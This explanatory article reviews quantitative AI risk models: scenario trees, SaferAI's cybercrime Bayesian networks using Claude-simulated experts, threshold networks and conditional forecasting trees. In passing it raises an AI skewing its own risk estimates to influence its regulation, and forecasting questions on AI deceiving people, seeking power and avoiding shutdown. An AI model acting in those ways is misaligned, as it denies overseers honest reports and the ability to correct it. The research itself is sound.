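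A gap of that size matters a great deal when the probabilities of several links are multiplied. In a chain of five links, 40% on each gives a total of 1%, and 70% on each gives 17%. *Appendix M* of the thesis suggests that two extractions with the same causal paths are equivalent for many purposes. That is reasonable for seeing what an author thinks depends on what, but not for estimating a risk.

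Gaps in a text cause more difficulty than vague wording. Carlsmith gives six probabilities, but a network with dozens of variables needs many more, which have to come from somewhere else. For example, to show how the network could help evaluate a policy, Meyer sets the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system at 0.7 and attributes this figure to Carlsmith's model, though none of Carlsmith's six steps has that value. In this example, a safety certificate that cut that chance to between 0.1 and 0.2 would reduce existential risk from about 5% to 1.2%. This reduction is little more than the certificate's assumed effect carried through the chain. A reader who saw only the finished network could easily mistake the added numbers for Carlsmith's.

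### A tree of scenarios that can't overlap

Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* instead presents an online tree in which users enter their own probabilities, see how changes affect their total and compare their views with other people's. The project was part of the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people entering the field. The branches at each level of the tree are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

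The tree first asks whether AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely at all. If it does, the danger comes either from several AI systems or from a single dominant one. A dominant AI either has an internal model of what would cause a catastrophe or lacks one, and if it has one, it either expects its actions to lead to catastrophe or does not. Each scenario also has a probability that catastrophe follows. The total is the sum, over all scenarios, of

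P(scenario) × P(catastrophe | scenario)

Suppose a user assigns a 50% probability to AI making no difference, 20% to danger from several AIs and 30% to danger from a single one. If the chances of catastrophe in these cases are 1%, 10% and 20% respectively, the total probability of catastrophe is 0.5% + 2% + 6% = 8.5%. The calculation has no gates to choose between and can't count the same catastrophe twice.

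Exclusive branches also have disadvantages. In Pilditch's network, changing the probability of misaligned goals updates everything that depends on it. In the tree, someone who learns that alignment is easier than they thought has to lower the chance of catastrophe separately in every scenario this affects, and may forget some. The project calls its branches independent as well as mutually exclusive, but they can't be independent in the usual sense, since knowing that one scenario has occurred rules out the others. Real events may also not fit into a single branch. If several AIs compete until one wins, the danger has come from both branches, and users have to choose one.

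The tree can also give surprising results. One reader of Herrington's post pointed out that an AI's knowledge that an existential catastrophe is possible seems related to its strategic competence, yet a higher probability for that node raises the total probability of catastrophe. Moving probability to a branch raises the total only if a catastrophe is more likely there than on the branches that lose it, which depends on the probabilities later in the tree.

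Members of the same project also built other versions. A participant's account, *Are we locked into p doom* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), describes one they worked on together. This version began with dangerous AI and split into the capacity of the model and its environment. The environment had only two nodes, favourable human policy and a continuing capacity for development, and the participant thought it reasonable to regard both as already certain. Putting probabilities on them therefore told users almost nothing, but it could still distort the answer. A cautious user who had no real doubt about either node but gave each 90% instead of 100% would lower the total by 19%.

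## Bayesian networks of AI-enabled cybercrime

Police forces and security companies record some of the losses that cybercrime causes each year, so models of cybercrime can draw partly on data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine Bayesian networks, each for a different kind of attack. SaferAI, a research organisation, led the project, and a companion paper explains the general method.

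### Four factors

Each network estimates the expected damage in a year, in US dollars, as a product:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers estimate these factors first for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, and then for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability. Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
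|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 260 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Probability of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $56 million | 2.8 | |

Together, the four changes nearly triple the damage, though none is large on its own. The last column uses the logarithm of each multiplier, which turns the product into a sum that can be divided into shares. Murray and colleagues use the same calculation to find which factor matters most in each scenario.

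### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method with six steps: choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the factors without AI, choose measures of AI ability, estimate the factors again for each level of ability, and combine the estimates. They have tested it mainly on cybercrime, but also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

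Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possible scenarios. The team removed unrealistic and near-duplicate ones, favoured those with a history of real cases, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The final nine are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and the finding that AI increases the risk in most of them is unsurprising.

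In the second step, the team divides the probability of success into stages, using a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers may need to achieve. In the models, each included stage either succeeds or fails, and an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Where several methods could complete a stage, the model uses an AND gate, an OR gate or a third type called CHOICE, for an attacker who can try only one method. With two independent methods that work 40% and 30% of the time, an OR gate gives a 58% chance of completing the stage, while an attacker limited to one method has at most a 40% chance.

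The estimates for cybercrime without AI come from government agencies, law enforcement, security companies and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. The evidence is thin because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A specialist reviewed each model. To check that such a review catches mistakes, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the team tested only one reviewer.

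### Turning test scores into probabilities

Nobody has measured how much a given AI system increases the number of attackers or their chance of success, so the team uses benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) as indirect evidence. They examined more than 20 and chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

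The researchers rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and select five. For each selected task, they ask experts to suppose that an AI system can reliably solve every task up to that one but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had full use of that system. The estimates for the five tasks give five points on a curve that relates benchmark performance to each factor.

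This step depends heavily on judgement, because the experts have to infer from a competition puzzle what else the AI could do, and then what criminals would do with it. Some factors are only remotely connected to the benchmarks. For example, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in the phishing scenario.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method is the best-known procedure for this kind of expert elicitation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to work published in 1963 and lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer separately, see an anonymised summary of the group's answers, then answer again. They can learn from one another without deferring to the most senior or talkative members.

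SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which the experts also talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to reduce the kind of overconfidence that Raiffa found at DuPont and Ford.

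The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminals. The model has ten factors, and estimating each at five levels of ability takes 50 estimates. Each estimate consists of four numbers and there were two rounds, so each expert would have given about 400 numbers. The team shortened the task by leaving out factors that were already at 85% or more without AI. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the rounds.

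Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It doesn't measure whether the experts were right, because the whole group could be wrong.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while quantities have no upper limit. Some answers also suggest fatigue or misunderstanding. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure without AI and gave a figure with AI that was a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

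### From estimates to a distribution of damage

The network's root variables are the hardest tasks that the AI can solve on the two benchmarks. Arrows run from them to the factors, and each stage of an attack also depends on the one before it. For each expert, the probability of a successful attack is

P(success) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*)

where *s*ᵢ means that stage *i* succeeds and *B* is the relevant benchmark result. Conditioning on only the previous stage is enough if an attack stops at its first failure, because reaching one stage then implies success at all the earlier ones.

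A program turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. For quantities, it uses a distribution with lower limit *a*, most likely value *m*, upper limit *b* and mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly damage.

Drawing all the factors from the same expert preserves any tendency for someone who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about others. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, this can give a much higher average than mixing different people's answers. It also gives outliers a lot of influence. If eight experts thought AI would double the damage and a ninth thought it would multiply it by 40, the average multiplier would be 6.2. In SaferAI's results from the human experts, the mean likewise lies above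 the middle half of the distribution.

This distribution describes uncertainty about the *average* year, and actual years can vary much more. An attack that causes $10 billion of damage once a decade causes $1 billion a year on average, but none in most years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and suggest modelling these separately.

The model is a Bayesian network in a limited sense. It can calculate forward from AI ability to damage, but Murray and colleagues note that it can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as the probability that one stage succeeded given that another did. It makes little use of the updating that Pearl's message passing was designed for. For most purposes, it multiplies uncertain numbers together and repeats the calculation thousands of times.

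### Language models playing experts

Nine models would require thousands of estimates, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well enough to give them. For the eight models that the human experts did not work on, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds and temperaments. Each one analysed the benchmark task, made an initial estimate, checked it for overconfidence and gave a final estimate. A second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the team used only one round. A human specialist reviewed the results for implausible values.

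The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company ransomware model, to compare them with the nine people.

| | Language model compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Spread between experts | Narrower |
| Harder benchmark task | Sometimes a *lower* estimate, which human experts' totals did not show |
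| Increase in total damage | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

The last row follows from the second because three of the four factors in the total are quantities. If the language model's estimates for all three were 54% lower, the total would be ten times lower. Close agreement on probabilities can therefore still leave a large difference in the total.

The lower estimates could be right. The simulated experts were more sceptical that an AI good at competition puzzles would be useful in real attacks, as are some human experts. But the estimates that fall as the AI improves are logical errors, since under the question's assumptions the better system can also do everything the weaker one can. The narrow spread may also simply reflect a lack of independence, since one language model played all five experts.

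*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, also warns that if AI systems estimate the risk from AI, errors in their training could affect both the risk and the estimate. A more capable system might recognise that its answers will influence how people regulate it, and adjust them. SaferAI's results show no sign of this. Because human experts are so scarce, the workshop's participants did not reject simulated ones, but they wanted human oversight and tests against known answers.

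### Seven of nine

The main results compare two levels of AI ability with a world without useful AI. The lower level is the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The higher level is "saturation", where an AI can solve all the tasks in both benchmarks.

| Scenario | Attackers | Expected damage with 2025 AI | Probability of success with 2025 AI |
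|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Hobbyists | Higher (largest increase) | Higher |
| Data breach | Level 2 | Higher | Not higher |
| Theft and sale of access | Level 2 | Higher | Higher |
| Denial of service | Level 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies | Level 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | Level 3 | Lower | Higher |
| Disruption of a small infrastructure facility | Level 4 | Higher | Higher |
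| Disruption of a large infrastructure facility | Level 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | Leading states | Lower | Not higher |

(The levels come from a five-point scale that runs from hobbyists at 1 to the most capable states at 5.)

At saturation, the estimated risk is higher still. The results don't show AI consistently helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor drives the increase in every case, but the number of attempts per attacker is never the most important one. The simulated experts thought limited infrastructure and the danger of being caught would keep that number down.

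The two decreases look more like a side effect of the method than a finding about crime. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline range was wide and lopsided, which alone can lower the mean. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Its mean, by the formula above, is 23.5. If a simulated expert says that AI would raise the most likely value to 12, with a range from 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12, about half the baseline mean, even though the most likely value has risen by a fifth. Murray and colleagues identify this problem. It may also have reduced some of the seven increases.

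The models show little sign that AI lets ransomware criminals move on to larger, better-defended victims. Most of the growth is in attacks on small companies. For infrastructure, the models show more attackers targeting large facilities as AI improves, but successful attacks on these facilities increase less than those on small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They think the models can still help compare risks and set priorities. That seems optimistic for comparisons between scenarios, because the differences may come from how the simulated experts handled a particular baseline.

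### When the benchmarks run out

SaferAI's method requires benchmarks that the best AI systems are still far from completing, and Cybench no longer meets this condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, four months after SaferAI published its models. According to *Section 3*, an online digest of the card's cybersecurity chapter, Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave them (35 of the 40). Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about its best systems.

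Scores on BountyBench started much lower, and it is less clear how close today's systems are to completing it. They very probably score well above 12.5%, given how far AI has advanced on similar tests.

Because Cybench is saturated, the models' results for "current" AI are out of date, and factors that depend on the benchmark should now take their saturated values. More seriously, those factors can't rise any further. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, so the network gives them the same values for every factor tied to that benchmark. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. A risk model should be able to represent the difference Anthropic was worried about, whether or not Anthropic was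 right.

SaferAI is working to add other evidence, including incident reports and results from "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that an AI has to attack from start to finish. Cyber ranges may also soon become too easy. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. Replacing a benchmark also requires new estimates from the experts, since their existing ones refer to particular tasks.

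### Would it be better to ask for the total?

One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's LessWrong post summarising its work, doubted that the detailed questions were worth asking. He suggested describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then account for things the network leaves out, such as more criminals joining in when an attack becomes profitable, or companies spending more on defence as their losses grow.

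SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more. Some older studies also found that breaking a quantity into parts improves estimates. The commenter answered that agreement on narrow questions is a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every part but not about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and a network designed by one team hides this disagreement. The researchers conceded that combining the answers might cancel the gain from easier questions. But they argued that experts who give different totals may have different scenarios in mind, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from.

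GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is closer to the direct approach. It reports expert forecasts of a specific outcome, a self-spreading program that causes at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The experts' median probability roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to help build such a program was widely available. Median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about what to do in response.

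The obvious test is to put each kind of question to a separate group of experts and compare the totals. SaferAI would like to do this but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

### A network for deciding when to act

The Berkeley proposal by Jackson and colleagues starts from a different problem. AI companies have published thresholds for cyber risk that are meant to trigger extra safeguards, but many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Most also treat danger as either present or absent. The company Magic is an exception, as one of its criteria is a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

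Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold into measurable variables, connect them in a Bayesian network, and calculate the probability that the threshold has been crossed. The final variable might have the states low, medium, high and intolerable. The network would include defences as well as attacks. Analysts could also reason backward from an intolerable outcome to the developments most likely to produce it.

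The white paper illustrates this with phishing. A small network links variables for attackers, such as an AI's command of language, and for defenders, such as email filtering, to whether an employee opens a malicious message. Jackson and colleagues call the network illustrative and don't calculate a probability of crossing any threshold, but they collect evidence that could inform such an estimate. In a 2024 study they cite, people clicked on 54% of messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, another AI system detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms.

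If a filter with that detection rate screens every message, the chance that an AI-written one gets through and works is 0.0275 × 0.54, or about 1.5%, far below the 12% for an ordinary message with no filter. Any filter that stops more than 78% of AI-written messages would keep the risk per message below 12%. Whether the same attacking AI crosses a threshold could therefore depend on how many organisations use good filters, which a test of the AI alone can't reveal. The calculation leaves out the number of messages, which AI may also increase, and attackers who adapt to the filter.

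The same report cites an industry group's count of about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of 311%. This evidence would be easy to misuse, because attributing the whole increase to AI would ignore everything else that changed in those five years. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

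A network can't determine which outcomes are intolerable, and Jackson and colleagues treat this as a question for society. Somebody also has to decide what probability should trigger action. If pausing a deployment means a loss of one unit and an intolerable outcome means a loss of 20, and a pause would prevent that outcome, then pausing is worthwhile when the outcome's probability is above 5%. If the outcome means a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Adding choices and values to the Berkeley network would make it an influence diagram.

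### Tests of validity

For a network like this, Jackson and colleagues recommend adapting a set of tests that researchers use to check psychological measures. They give five examples:

| Test | Question about the network |
|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does the structure match established accounts of how attacks unfold? |
| Face validity | Do specialists think it measures what it is supposed to? |
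| Content validity | Does it include all the important variables? |
| Concurrent validity | Do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as exercises in which experts attack a system to test it? |
| Predictive validity | Given the earlier data, would it have predicted later incidents? |

The first three validity tests mostly check that the network agrees with what experts already believe, so they would miss a mistake that the whole field shares. Predictive validity is the hardest to fake and to test. The white paper suggests testing it on two campaigns from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored espionage operation. Anyone who builds a network now knows about both campaigns, so a successful "prediction" would be weak evidence. Publishing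 a network's probabilities before the incidents happen would be a more convincing test.

### The workshop's objections

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is unusually frank about the limits of risk models, given that its lead authors include researchers from both the SaferAI and Berkeley projects. One of its main concerns is that most models assume their inputs are independent. Representing dependence is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

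Ignoring links between the factors can make the average total much too low, as with the steps of Carlsmith's argument. SaferAI's networks avoid part of this problem by using one expert's answers at a time and by making the factors depend on AI ability. But they don't represent any remaining links, such as one between the probability of success and the number of people who attempt an attack.

The models are also static. They describe one likely path of attack against defences that stay the same, while real attackers and defenders respond to one another within days. Modellers could add a copy of the network for each period, but each copy needs more estimates. Rebuilding the model often is simpler. Participants wanted updates on fixed dates and after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. They doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

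SaferAI's nine models cover only part of cybercrime, as any list of scenarios would. The method handles completely new kinds of attack especially badly because it multiplies a baseline. If nobody attempts an attack today, its baseline is zero, and so is the result for any multiplier. The workshop paper suggests that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds. This is doubtful for SaferAI's totals, because other assumptions push the estimates up. The models give every attacker unrestricted use of the AI, as if safeguards always failed, and they leave out any improvement in defences. Without knowing which errors are larger, nobody can treat the totals as a lower or an upper bound.

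### Validation without outcomes

Models of the catastrophes that most concern AI researchers can't be checked against historical records, as an insurer can check a flood model, because those catastrophes have never happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* presents this as a dilemma that the workshop did not resolve.

Ordinary cybercrime is a partial exception. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model is probably wrong. This check is hard to carry out because incident databases rarely record whether AI was involved, and as more criminals use it, there will be no group without AI to compare them with. Published losses also depend heavily on what they count. The FBI recorded about $70 million in losses from phishing complaints in 2024, while an estimate that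 SaferAI cites puts the cost of all cybercrime in the hundreds of billions.

The workshop's participants proposed several partial tests. Trials can measure how much better novices perform a task with AI than without it, and researchers can compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Sensitivity analysis can identify inputs that hardly affect the answer, so modellers can put less effort into them. Modellers can also list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and review the list when new information arrives.

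The participants' broader answer was to build several models with different structures and compare them, as climate scientists do. Disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter, but agreement is harder to interpret because models that use the same experts and benchmarks tend to share the same mistakes. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but models of AI catastrophes have no such record.

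Several models may also produce the same ranking even if their totals are far apart. One might estimate yearly damage at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, and both might rank protective measure A as more helpful than B. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

SaferAI's formula shows when this is right. It multiplies the four factors, so cutting any one of them by 30% cuts the total by 30%, whatever the others are. A measure that lowers the probability of success by 30% reduces the total more than one that lowers the number of attackers by 20%, even if the estimate of damage per attack is wrong by a factor of ten. This holds only within one scenario, because choosing between a 30% cut in ransomware and a 50% cut in phishing requires knowing both totals. The comparison also assumes that the effect of each measure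 is known, and that attackers don't respond by, for example, making more attempts.

The American reactor study of 1975 is the best precedent for trusting a model's rankings more than its probabilities. Reviewers had good reasons to doubt the study's probabilities, and in 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for part of the findings. But the study had concluded that small failures contributed more to the danger than the dramatic accidents regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such small failures that same year. SaferAI's researchers cite this as evidence that even a flawed first attempt can be useful. It is only one case, though, and the engineers of 1975 could examine the reactors they were modelling.

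### What the EU asks for

Companies now have a regulatory reason to produce such models. Developers of the most advanced systems who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to modelling systemic risks as well as estimating them. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what they are. A company could presumably comply with anything from a written scenario to a full Bayesian network.

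California's law SB 53 is more specific about outcomes, requiring developers of frontier AI to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. SaferAI's models also produce figures in dollars, but these are estimates of expected yearly damage, which is the same for a thousand attacks costing $1 million each as for a single attack costing $1 billion. The law is mainly about the single large attack.

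Some workshop participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should then challenge those models using independent information. They warned that an organisation that helps a developer with its model should not later audit that model. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a dangerous scenario in good faith before a safeguard is ready, because a company that expects to be sued over its own risk model has a reason not to build a good one.

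## Choosing which events to put in a tree

The people who built the trees and networks described so far mostly chose events from the literature and their own judgement. Another approach is to build the tree from the events that would most change people's estimates of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried this between May 2022 and October 2023 and reported the results in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the institute counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

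### Measuring how informative an event is

Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and considers two earlier events, X and Y.

| | Event X | Event Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 50% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 30% | 12% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does not | 5% | 8% |
| Expected reduction in squared error | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |

For both events, the two possible estimates average to 10%, as they must. The squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 10% expects a squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Learning whether an event happened reduces this expected error by the average squared change in the estimate. For X that is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.0100, and for Y it is 0.02² = 0.0004. X is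 therefore 25 times as informative, even though it is much easier to guess whether X will happen.

McCaslin and colleagues use logarithms instead of squares. If an estimate changes from *p* to *q*, the gain is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They average this over the two outcomes and divide by the gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe that learning the event's outcome would remove on average, which is 13.6% for X and 0.7% for Y. Logarithms give more weight to changes in small probabilities, which matters when some forecasters start from 0.1%.

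The score depends entirely on the person's own beliefs, so an event can score highly with someone who is wrong about what it means. A high score also doesn't show that knowing the answer would change what anyone does, unlike a high value of information in the developer's decision tree.

### From interviews to dated questions

The institute interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction. They then suggested events that might happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. People tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since the score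 can't be calculated without that probability.

The interviews produced 75 candidate events, and a team of writers turned about 60 of them into questions with dates and criteria for settling them. This changed some of the ideas. One expert had imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of administration, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question is whether AI systems will do any of five things by 2030, such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year or keeping 5% of its adult citizens from voting in a national election. That is much easier to settle, but it leaves out the inadequate response.

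To make a shortlist, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and five of the institute's staff and collaborators answered on behalf of the experts. These stand-ins' ratings of the 2030 questions were strongly negatively correlated with the ratings that real experts later gave. One question, about AI buying goods on its own, made the shortlist only because the researchers had drawn it at random from the low-rated ones, yet it came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the discarded questions may therefore have been better than those kept.

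The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts answered only three or six questions each, so no question has more than six expert answers. On average the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: chance of event | Experts: uncertainty removed |
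|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of assets, voting, travel or similar, by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Specialists think cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible, by 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
| A leading company's AI deceives people, by 2030 | 32% | 1.0% | 66% | 0.9% |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
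| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power, by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters seem to care more about visible harm, and the experts more about whether alignment has succeeded. But within each group, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant, and single answers had a large effect. One superforecaster gave the event in the top row a 0.5% chance, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if the event happened. That answer scores 25%, while the other seven superforecasters average about 0.5% on the same question.

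Seven of the superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four of the events: the loss of access, the pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Their average estimate would be 10.7 times as high as it was then if all four happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. A tree needs these combined estimates because the separate scores of related events can't simply be added.

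### Comparison with popular questions

The institute compared 13 of its questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public makes forecasts. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by about 2030, the institute's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

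The direction of this result isn't surprising, since people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, such as whether an AI will make a good film or beat a grandmaster at chess. The size of the advantage is less certain. Leaving out the one extreme answer about lost access would lower the average for the institute's 2030 questions by about a third. The same superforecasters had also helped to shortlist most of the institute's questions.

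The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives instructions for writing sub-questions that could be used for this. The sub-questions should help with the final forecast, differ from one another, make sense to someone who doesn't know the main question, and have answers that aren't almost certain. The last requirement can't replace a measure of informativeness, because event Y is as uncertain as an event can be and is still nearly useless.

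### What would settle a disagreement

An event can also be useful because it would bring two people's estimates closer together. In April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for such events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

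Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, one of the best for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

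The group medians show why the effect is so small. If METR found these abilities, the concerned group would stay at 25% and the sceptics would rise to 1%, leaving them 24 points apart. If it didn't, the concerned group would fall to about 23% and the sceptics would stay at 0.1%. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate ever reaching 1%, because otherwise it should already be higher.

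Some questions were expected to widen the gap between the two groups. The one expected to widen it most was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if it didn't happen, the concerned group's estimate would rise to 32% while the sceptics' would stay the same. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which gives little idea of what evidence would persuade them.

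Faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI are popular topics in the debate, but none of them would change the median person's forecast in either group.

Most of the disagreement was about later events and how to reason about them, so no event due by 2030 could settle much of it. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which they put at 40% and 30% respectively. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

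The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Small changes of mind may also be normal in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said at least one side's beliefs had shifted, 24% said neither side's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

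The method may have missed part of the disagreement. An online essay, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, points out that people may divide the world into different variables. A list of separate yes-or-no questions about the same final outcome doesn't show how each person thinks the events are connected. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask how participants would react if several surprising events happened together, which might reduce the disagreement much more than any one of them would.

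### Which events have come due

Most of the 75 events are dated 2030 or later. The only one due in 2026 requires at least two of three things: three academic review articles written entirely by AI in reasonably prominent journals, three apps written entirely by AI in commercial use, and a survey in which over 70% of leading authors in mechanical engineering say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The apps very probably exist. The articles are harder to verify, and someone would have to run the survey. This event didn't reach the shortlist, so its outcome would be a poor test of anyone's considered predictions.

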